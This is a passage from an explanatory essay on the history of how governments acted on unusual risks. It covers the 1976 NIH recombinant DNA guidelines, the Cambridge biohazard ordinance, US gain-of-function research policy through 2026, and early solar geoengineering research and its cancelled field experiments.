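The NIH guidelines applied this principle by giving every permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The laboratory ratings ran from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. P3 laboratories kept their air pressure lower than the rest of the building's so that air would leak in rather than out.

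The biological ratings ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in a healthy gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain or the plasmid so that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. If an accident released 1,000 such bacteria, the chance of one surviving would be about 1 in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, and some 10,000 of those could survive. The guidelines therefore barred cultures of more than ten litres when the DNA was known to make a harmful product. EK3 required the same weakness as EK2, confirmed by tests in animals.

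The table gives some of the pairings for experiments that put a mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Organism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

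Primate DNA had the strictest rating because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people, or genes that might work in the human body. Researchers could drop one step on either scale if they purified a single fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 organism for approval, so experiments with mixed primate DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and few existed. The guidelines also banned six kinds of experiment, including any that used genes for very powerful toxins and any deliberate release into the environment.

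These were guidelines rather than regulations, and many of them used the word "should". NIH could enforce them because it paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA work and could withhold its support. A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard, describe the containment and certify that suitable facilities existed, and the reviewers who judged the science also judged those answers. The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that it would send the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded, but private companies could ignore them.

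NIH also opened an Office of Recombinant DNA Activities in 1976, which brings the risk to step 3. The guidelines partly reached step 4, a binding rule, because they were mandatory for anyone who took federal money.

### Frankenstein at the city council

Strangeness played a role mostly after the scientists had got what they asked for. The National Library of Medicine says that science fiction such as Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a lethal microbe from space, fed public fears. The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had barely covered the subject then ran scare headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months later. The headlines, if they affected politicians at all, made them more interested.

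The loudest reaction came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He called hearings, where he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, according to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. He also warned that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to Cambridge Day.

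In 1977 Vellucci wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about newspaper reports of a "strange, orange-eyed creature" in Dover, Massachusetts, and a "hairy, nine foot creature" in New Hampshire. He asked the academy to check whether the creatures had any connection with recombinant DNA experiments. Gizmodo, which prints the letter, treats it as political showmanship, and that is probably right, given what he did later. In 1982 the Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, wanted to move to Cambridge. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci privately promised his support but said of the public hearing, "I'm going to roast you".

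Vellucci's other questions in 1976 were much less strange. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what the universities poured into sewers that overflowed into the river. Scheffler argues that these questions mattered most in the long run, because they made recombinant DNA a matter of local public health. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might injure their residents' health.

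### How a citizens' board wrote the rules

Vellucci wanted a two-year ban on the riskier experiments. The council instead chose a three-month pause, later extended to six, and appointed a review board of eight residents, including physicians, clerical workers and a former mayor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It considered only whether the experiments threatened the health of people in Cambridge, and excluded the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering.

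In January 1977 the board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council made most of the board's recommendations law the next month. The ordinance banned P4 work, required all other research to follow the NIH guidelines, and set up a five-member Biohazards Committee to oversee them. It also covered privately funded researchers, which had been the aim of one councillor, Clem, interviewed for WGBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit to record his opposition.

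Cambridge reached step 4 within about eight months of the first hearing. Fear put the subject on the agenda, but a hundred hours of patient work by a board of non-biologists produced the ordinance. The board could work quickly because the NIH guidelines already existed. Otherwise, it would have had to invent a containment system or choose between a ban and doing nothing.

Many local biologists expected the ordinance to cripple them. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had signed the Berg letter, complained that it forbade work that NIH allowed. Yet when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle" there was over, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. In 1981 the Genetics Institute gave up on nearby Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents came to question the company's plans.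 The ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away. WGBH reports that scientists credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology, but this overstates the hearings' effect, since Biogen's scientific advisers wanted Cambridge mainly because MIT and Harvard were there.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". He and others wanted a law that would cover every laboratory, including those of private companies. Donald Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH, counts 12 such bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978 in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. His account is first-hand and partisan. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to license laboratories, provided for inspections, and set fines for scientists of up to $10,000 a day for each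 violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that Kennedy's bill and one from the House got through their committees. Neither reached a floor vote.

Scientists' lobbying was one reason. In February 1977 Fredrickson invited leading scientists to NIH to read the penalties in some of the draft laws, and he says their indifference soon vanished. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that universities and scientific societies then campaigned against the Kennedy bill, which they thought would create an expensive and unnecessary bureaucracy. Walter Sullivan of the *New York Times* found it ironic that several of those who had first raised the alarm were now trying to weaken the law. His *Legislative the Laboratories* attributes this to new findings that had convinced them the work was safe.

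Those who wanted a law also disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Universities wanted one national standard, so that cities could not impose stricter ones. Harvard withdrew its support from Representative Paul Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the language on overriding local rules. Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, and Rogers produced a rival version, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A law that let Cambridge add its own restrictions would have exposed a university to new penalties while giving it little protection.

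Meanwhile, experts were lowering their estimates of the danger. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed what was known about *E. coli* K-12 and the plasmids and viruses that researchers used with it. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted specialists in infection, who thought K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Some of the evidence was not new, since the 1976 guidelines had already noted that K-12 rarely settles in the gut. The estimates fell partly because different experts were now judging the evidence.

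The best-known experiment was the Rowe-Martin study, which tested whether mice would catch a mouse virus from bacteria carrying its DNA. Opponents sued to block it, and the court rejected their request for an injunction only in March 1978. Fredrickson says legislators' enthusiasm had been cooling since 1977, so the study's results can't have started the change, though they could later confirm it.

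It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most, because the lobbyists used the new evidence as their main argument. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, add that the benefits were becoming obvious. In 1978 scientists used the technique to make human insulin. Congress also had less need to act, because the NIH guidelines covered most of the research and most companies followed them voluntarily. All of these explanations could be true even if no one in Congress found the risk absurd.

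NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages. A revision at the end of 1978 exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. In January 1980 NIH eased the rules for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted such research. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money. The scientists at Asilomar had planned to loosen precautions as knowledge improved, so the relaxation did not simply reflect a loss of interest.

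### Did high-status insiders make the risk respectable?

The usual lesson of this history is that officials listen to a strange warning if it comes from eminent people inside the field. The Berg letter fits that lesson well, since its signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and within three months NIH set up the committee they wanted.

An earlier episode shows that scientists' eminence could also keep government out. During the 1960s prominent biologists talked openly about cloning great men and redesigning human genes. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the social and ethical questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how two Nobel laureates, Arthur Kornberg and Joshua Lederberg, told the Senate not to interfere. The commission that Congress finally created in 1974 dealt with research on human subjects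 and did not cover recombinant DNA. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1968 nobody could do most of what the biologists were describing. But it suggests that what eminent insiders ask for matters as much as their eminence. Congress also held back in 1977, when eminent scientists asked it to.

The Berg letter also had practical advantages that asteroid researchers lacked. The scientists wanted restrictions on themselves, so no outside industry fought them at the start. NIH could already set conditions on its grants, and Fredrickson didn't need a new law or an expensive telescope. The feared accident involved bacteria and viruses, and laboratories already had methods for containing dangerous ones. A warning from less famous scientists might have succeeded under the same conditions, though probably more slowly.

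Insiders also had interests of their own. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the NIH committee, pointed out that people might see its members as having a stake in the rules because they did such experiments themselves. He wanted NIH to consult a wider range of people. Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976, which many of the scientists resented. The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

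There is little sign that the scientists who spoke up damaged their careers. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, partly for his work on recombinant DNA. But Distillations recounts that in March 1977, when he was at the centre of a national controversy, he was asked whether he would do the same again and replied, "I don't know what I would answer". A scientist who watched this might well have kept quiet about the next danger for fear of regulation rather than ridicule.

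### What Asilomar left out

Critics have complained since 1975 that the conference considered only whether material from an experiment might escape the laboratory. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer said that year that it did not explicitly consider the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends" and excluded possible abuses of the research (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had told the participants in an open letter that the public needed to be involved in such decisions.

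The guidelines' most serious omission was deliberate misuse, since someone who wants to make a weapon will not follow a safety code. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons and voted against it. Its members reasoned that the international convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons, whatever the technique. They were right about the law, but the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly running a large biological weapons programme. A condition on American research grants would not have stopped that programme, so the committee's decision probably made little practical difference. But it left the guidelines without a provision on deliberate misuse, which later rules for pathogen research had to address.

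The best defence of the narrow agenda is that it allowed agreement. Molecular biologists could give useful advice on laboratory precautions such as controlled air pressure and weakened bacteria, and NIH could enforce them. The biologists had no special authority on whether anyone should redesign the human species, and a four-day meeting that tried to settle that question might have produced nothing. The Cambridge board, which had no research to protect, limited its agenda in much the same way. This is a good argument for dealing with laboratory safety first, but a weaker defence of what happened afterwards. Once the laboratory rules were working, neither the scientists nor Congress put comparable effort into the other questions.

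A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 covered much of what the first had left out. Historians and biologists brought together 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists pathogen research, biological weapons and artificial intelligence among the subjects. Some participants still thought the meeting was too friendly to industry and technology. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, summed up the meeting's attitude as "Move fast, don't ask questions".

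Participants at the meeting drafted separate statements, called entreaties, rather than a single verdict. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that an entreaty could be published if at least 30 participants, about one in ten, agreed to sign it. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 were published. In 1975 an NIH committee was already waiting to turn the conference's recommendations into rules, whereas the 27 entreaties went to a university library, where policymakers can consult them.

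## Gain-of-function research: repeated alarms and unstable rules

NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA to prevent accidents, and they did not cover deliberate misuse. In 2011 two studies of bird flu made officials worry about both accidents and misuse. They also brought the term "gain-of-function research" into politics, where it means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

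The table lists the main steps the US government has taken since then. "Partly 4" on the uptake scale means a rule binds only those who take federal money, as the 1976 guidelines did.

| Step | What prompted it | Sponsor | Main worry | Uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 policy on research open to misuse | Bird flu studies | NIH and its biosecurity advisers | Publication and terrorism | Partly 4 |
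| 2014 funding pause | Accidents in government laboratories | White House science office | Accidents | Partly 4, for three years |
| 2017 review framework | The official study that began with the pause | White House science office, health department | Accidents and misuse | Partly 4 |
| 2024 policy | COVID-19 | Biden White House | American money for risky experiments | Partly 4 on paper, but NIH never applied it |
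| 2025 order and 2026 funding ban | COVID-19 and a new president | Trump White House, NIH director | Blame for the pandemic | Partly 4 |

### Two bird flu studies

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, compared with roughly 1% for COVID-19 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). But nearly all the H5N1 patients had caught it from birds, and it rarely passed from person to person. In 2011, NIH-funded scientists announced that they had made a version that could spread between mammals. The announcement fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, even though nobody had been hurt.

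The first argument was about whether journals should publish the results, which might help a terrorist. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it voted to support publication. The reversal does not show that the board had come to see the danger as absurd. Journals are a poor place to control such research, because by the time a paper arrives the virus already exists and many people know how the work was done. Also in March 2012, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to check the projects they funded for research that could be misused.

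Researchers working on the virus also stopped voluntarily for about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013 and that the government released two more sets of rules the next month. Berg and his colleagues had called for a similar halt in 1974, but they wanted to postpone experiments before anyone did them, while the flu researchers stopped after the experiments that caused the alarm.

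### Accidents elsewhere, and a pause

In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory sent out anthrax that its staff wrongly believed was dead, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but the Congressional Research Service names both, along with the bird flu dispute, as reasons why the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS that October. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

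The accidents probably mattered because they happened in well-funded government laboratories, which people had trusted to be careful. They also changed what a sensible rule would look like, because leaving details out of a journal might hinder a terrorist but does nothing to prevent an accident.

The 2017 framework came out of the official study that the White House had begun at the same time as the pause, not from any new event. In January 2017 the White House science office described how agencies should review proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. In December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process that let funding resume, but no other department ever developed one.

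### Did anyone find it ridiculous?

There is little sign that ridicule held back policy in these years. Laboratory accidents were a familiar problem, and staff from the American biological warfare laboratories had held a safety conference as early as 1955. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and killed the mother of an infected researcher. An experiment that caused a pandemic would have been unprecedented, but each step towards such an accident was easy to imagine. The critics also had professional standing, and one of the best known, Marc Lipsitch, was a professor of epidemiology at Harvard. Official histories don't usually record jokes, so some mockery may have gone unnoticed, but the government acted within months of both alarms.

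It was also hard to define which research the rules should cover. Experiments can unintentionally make a virus more dangerous, so a rule based on scientists' aims will miss some risky work, but one based on every possible outcome could cover much of virology. The wording became important in a dispute over a study that NIH had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation. Some critics think the 2014 pause should have stopped the study. Others say the pause didn't cover it because it did not make the virus more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

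NIH was deciding whether its own grant needed extra scrutiny. Its control of the money had helped it impose the 1976 guidelines, but now gave it a reason to interpret the rules narrowly, since a strict reading could stop research it had already chosen to support. This conflict of interest made the decision about Wuhan hard for critics to trust, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

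Scientists had substantive as well as selfish reasons for wanting to keep control of their work. Viruses mutate whether or not anyone studies them, and virologists who defend the research argue that knowing which mutations matter helps health agencies spot a dangerous strain early and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Critics answer that the experiments have not produced vaccines or drugs, and that safer methods, such as computer modelling and work on universal vaccines, could bring the same benefits.

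Nobody has the data to settle whether the benefits of this research outweigh its risks. No single body collects reports of laboratory incidents, and some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened. Suppose an escape could start a pandemic that kills ten million people. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but if it is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one. The benefits are just as uncertain, because a vaccine that arrived a few weeks sooner in a pandemic could save far more lives than either toll. Because of this uncertainty, both sides can and do say that they are protecting the public.

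### How a "conspiracy theory" became the White House's position

The first recorded cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, the same city as the institute. Most of the scientific establishment and the media at first dismissed the idea that the virus had escaped from the institute, according to Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026). In February 2020 a group of scientists, including the head of the EcoHealth Alliance, published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin.

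The claim gradually became respectable. In 2021 another group of scientists called for an investigation that took both natural and laboratory origins seriously. Donald Trump, who had promoted the laboratory theory, was out of office by then, which may have made it easier for scientists to raise the question without seeming to take his side. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause, while the Democratic minority said that both origins remained plausible. In 2025 the new Trump administration replaced some government websites about COVID-19 with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a page that attributes the virus to a laboratory leak.

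The published scientific evidence mostly pointed to an animal origin. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies which found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and a 2024 study which placed the virus and susceptible animals in the same part of that market. In June 2025 a World Health Organization panel of 27 experts called an animal origin the best supported hypothesis, but said the question would remain open without more information, including records it needed to assess a laboratory leak. Investigators have never found an infected animal from the market or identified the first human case, and some US intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident with low to moderate confidence. Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, goes further and argues that the evidence is incompatible with every version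 of the laboratory theory proposed so far. The panel's position seems safer while so much information is missing.

So the claim gained political standing while the published evidence was moving against it. An accident at a virus laboratory is an ordinary sort of event, so resemblance to fiction can't have had much to do with the early dismissal. Who was making the claim mattered more. People also used the phrase "conspiracy theory" for very different ideas, from a technician catching a natural virus to the deliberate release of a weapon. Only a deliberate release needs a conspiracy to start the outbreak, though any of them might involve a cover-up.

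Some evidence suggests that scientists were less certain in private than in public, as we would expect if the label kept people quiet. *Featured Files* (2026), from Senator Rand Paul's office, says the diary of Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute until 2022, records that about half the scientists on an early call thought the virus looked "constructed". Paul, a Republican, has accused Fauci of covering up the truth, so his office is not a neutral guide to the diary. Scientists can also change their minds for good reasons as data come in. Fauci told Congress that the idea of a laboratory leak was not a conspiracy theory, according to Reason's *Should We Blame Fauci for the COVID Pandemic?*.

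Some researchers still use the "conspiracy theory" label. In an article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025) reposted, researchers who study emerging diseases complained that "conspiracy theories" about the origin of COVID-19 were hampering efforts to prevent the next pandemic. The label may have delayed a fair hearing for the laboratory theory by a year or so, but even an open-minded inquiry in early 2020 would have needed information that China did not share.

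### A policy replaced before it began

The pandemic drew far more attention to gain-of-function research than the bird flu studies had. In May 2024 the Biden White House merged its rules on research that could be misused with those on pathogens with pandemic potential, and required special review for more studies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. The new policy was narrower than one proposed in 2023.

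People on both sides of the scientific argument mostly liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he wanted the government to tell the public more about the projects it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worried about impeding useful research, was also largely positive but said much would depend on how officials interpreted the policy.

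Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and of life science research in countries of concern. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced two days later that the agency had dropped its plans to implement the policy and stopped accepting applications for the newly forbidden work.

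At the signing, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. But the deadline passed without a replacement, as Reason (2025) complained that September. None appeared until July 2026, more than ten months late. Meanwhile, agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics of the pause pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these projects were unlikely to start a pandemic.

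### The rules in late 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can go ahead if a new review body finds that it falls outside the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

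This system did not seem to be fully working by early December. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. One section gave them 120 days to publish guidance and another gave them 180, so that deadline was either 17 November or 16 January. No announcement of the review body or of NIH's guidance seems to have appeared. Until both exist, projects flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 1976 guidelines, much revised, also remain in force, although NIH proposed a replacement in August.

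Private laboratories are mostly outside these rules, and by one 2023 estimate they do about a quarter of the human pathogen research in the United States. Federal law regulates who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work, but no general law covers laboratory safety. According to the July policy, Congress would have to act to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk research, but it would not cover privately funded work.

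ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, promises "a single, clear standard". But Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's text supports him. Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so whether an experiment counts as forbidden may depend on how useful they expect it to be. Gronvall now thinks the policy is meant to chill all infectious disease research. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) says that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

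The new review body is meant to address the old complaint that funders police themselves. But the funding agencies will set it up, its members will include government officials, and it will only make recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the research. It should be more independent than a review inside NIH, and it must report on its recommendations every year, but it falls short of an outside regulator.

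### What partisanship changed

On 29 July 2026, the day after NIH announced the ban, Fauci appeared before a Senate committee that Paul chairs and declined to answer questions more than a hundred times, according to *Open the Files* (Harrison and Sachs, 2026). The following week, the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress. Few risks in biology have had so much political attention, and most of that attention was on past events.

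The parties are further apart on who was to blame than on whether to regulate. The Obama administration imposed the 2014 pause, and the Biden administration wrote the stricter rules of 2024. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, now thinks a laboratory leak is more likely than not. People can reject the laboratory theory and still want tighter laboratory safety. The virologist Jesse Bloom told NPR that governments should reduce the risk of outbreaks from both research and animals, whatever investigators conclude about the origin of COVID-19. That case is harder to make when a vote for stricter rules looks like a judgment of Fauci. Felicia Goodrum, another virologist, believes Paul's campaign is meant to sow distrust of scientists. She also believes that funding cuts and the dispute over the origin are already hindering research to prevent the next pandemic.

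Partisanship is probably one reason the rules became unstable. In January 2017 the Obama White House issued guidance on reviewing risky experiments less than two weeks before Trump took office. Trump's health department put it into practice that December, in a framework that was still in use more than seven years later. In 2025 Trump, again succeeding a Democrat, threw out a policy that both Lipsitch and Gronvall had praised. Between 2017 and 2025, the research had become part of an argument about who caused the pandemic.

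What happened in 2025 also has a more ordinary explanation. On his first day back in office, Trump told agencies to consider postponing any rules that had not yet taken effect, so the 2024 policy was at risk whatever its subject. It also had no statute behind it, although the 1976 guidelines had none either and have survived every change of president since Gerald Ford. A future president who thinks the laboratory theory was a smear could cancel the 2026 ban as easily as Trump cancelled the 2024 policy.

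## Solar geoengineering: from taboo to research funding and bans

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back to space. It is a proposed response to the risk of climate change, but it is also a risk itself. The best-known version would copy large volcanic eruptions. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the world by about 0.5°C for roughly two years (Hester and Segall, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, 2026). Aircraft could carry similar particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, but they would have to keep flying because the particles fall out within a year or two. If the flights stopped while the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming, most of that warming would return within several years, whereas 1°C of warming takes 40 years at the recent rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade.

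A government that takes solar geoengineering seriously can fund research on it or ban it, and both count as policy uptake. Britain has reached step 3 of the uptake scale for supporting research, with a £56.8 million programme. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have reached step 4 for restricting geoengineering, with bans motivated in large part by a false belief about aircraft.

### Why climate scientists stayed away

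American government advisers studied solar geoengineering long before most climate scientists would discuss it. In 1965 scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson suggested that scattering reflective particles over the oceans might offset warming. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences judged particles in the stratosphere "feasible, economical, and capable", according to The National Interest's *Climatic Engineering*. This amounts to step 2 on the research side, but no programme followed.

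In O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people saw it as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. Economists call this problem moral hazard, as when people take more risks once they have insurance. If voters think engineers can cool the planet cheaply, they may use research on it as an excuse not to pay for cleaner energy. Scientists kept quiet because they feared that politicians would like the idea too much, which is nearly the opposite of the giggle factor.

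The public may not react this way. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* describes a survey in which Americans, Britons and Canadians were more likely to reject than to accept using the technology so that people could keep burning fossil fuels. In small British focus groups, several participants said they would do more to save energy if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. But people don't always do what they tell researchers, and politicians and companies matter more here than households. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump said embracing the research might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. This was only one person's pitch, but scientists had feared that kind of argument.

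Environmentalists also objected that the technology might harm the ozone layer, alter weather patterns and start conflicts between countries, according to Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026). Early supporters such as Edward Teller and Lowell Wood can't have reassured them. The two men, whose plans for asteroids had caused trouble at Los Alamos in 1992, co-wrote a paper in 1997 on using particles to counter global warming. Ridicule probably played some part as well, since a headline writer still called the idea "bizarre" in 2026, but people who describe the taboo talk mostly about emissions and side effects and seldom mention ridicule.

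### A Nobel laureate and a Royal Society report

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on the ozone layer, did more than anyone else to weaken the taboo around solar geoengineering. The idea was still on the fringes of climate research in 2006, according to SRM360, a non-profit that publishes information about it. That year Crutzen published the essay *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* in the journal *Climatic Change*.

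The essay began with a dilemma about air pollution. Each year, burning fossil fuels released about 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide containing 55 million tonnes of sulphur. About half of this sulphur turned into particles that reflect sunlight. Governments want to remove these particles because they kill people who breathe them, but removing them speeds up warming. *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012), a critical discussion of the field, notes that Crutzen's main reason for studying geoengineering was to offset the extra warming as developing countries cleaned up their air.

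Crutzen suggested putting a much smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere. Particles last about a week near the ground but one to two years in the stratosphere, so each tonne would cool the Earth for 50 to 100 times as long. Crutzen wanted this only as an emergency measure and wrote that it should not excuse weak climate policies. However, Crutzen also wrote that research "should not be tabooed".

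Some people tried to stop the essay from appearing. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, supported publication and wrote in the same issue that the opponents' reasons were sincere but not wholly scientific. Nobody could easily accuse a scientist who had helped to explain ozone loss of not caring about the atmosphere, and an unknown chemist with the same calculations might have had more trouble.

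Lawrence and Crutzen write in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* that research on the subject was very limited before the mid-2000s and that this changed, particularly after Crutzen's essay. Crutzen was judging his own influence, and rapidly rising emissions in those years would have made scientists more interested in emergency measures anyway, but the essay gave them something respectable to cite.

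In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on geoengineering that put emission cuts first but also recommended that Britain spend about £10 million a year on research for ten years. The following year the climate scientists Ken Caldeira and David Keith called for an American research programme in *The Need for Climate Engineering Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argued that geoengineering might be the only affordable option that worked fast enough in a climate emergency.

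### Who stopped the experiments

Discussing the idea was much easier than testing it outdoors. In 2010 British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its engineers planned to hang a hose from a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump up a small amount of water. They only wanted to see how the hose behaved, and the water could not have affected the climate. Campaign groups objected that the test was a first step towards using the technology, and the funders postponed it in 2011. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a conflict of interest created by a patent application from people involved in the project.

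Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) would have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust about 20 kilometres up and measured what happened to it. The team first wanted to test the balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, objected to the technology and complained that nobody had consulted them. The Swedish Space Corporation then called off the flight, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard announced in March 2024 that the experiment would not go ahead.

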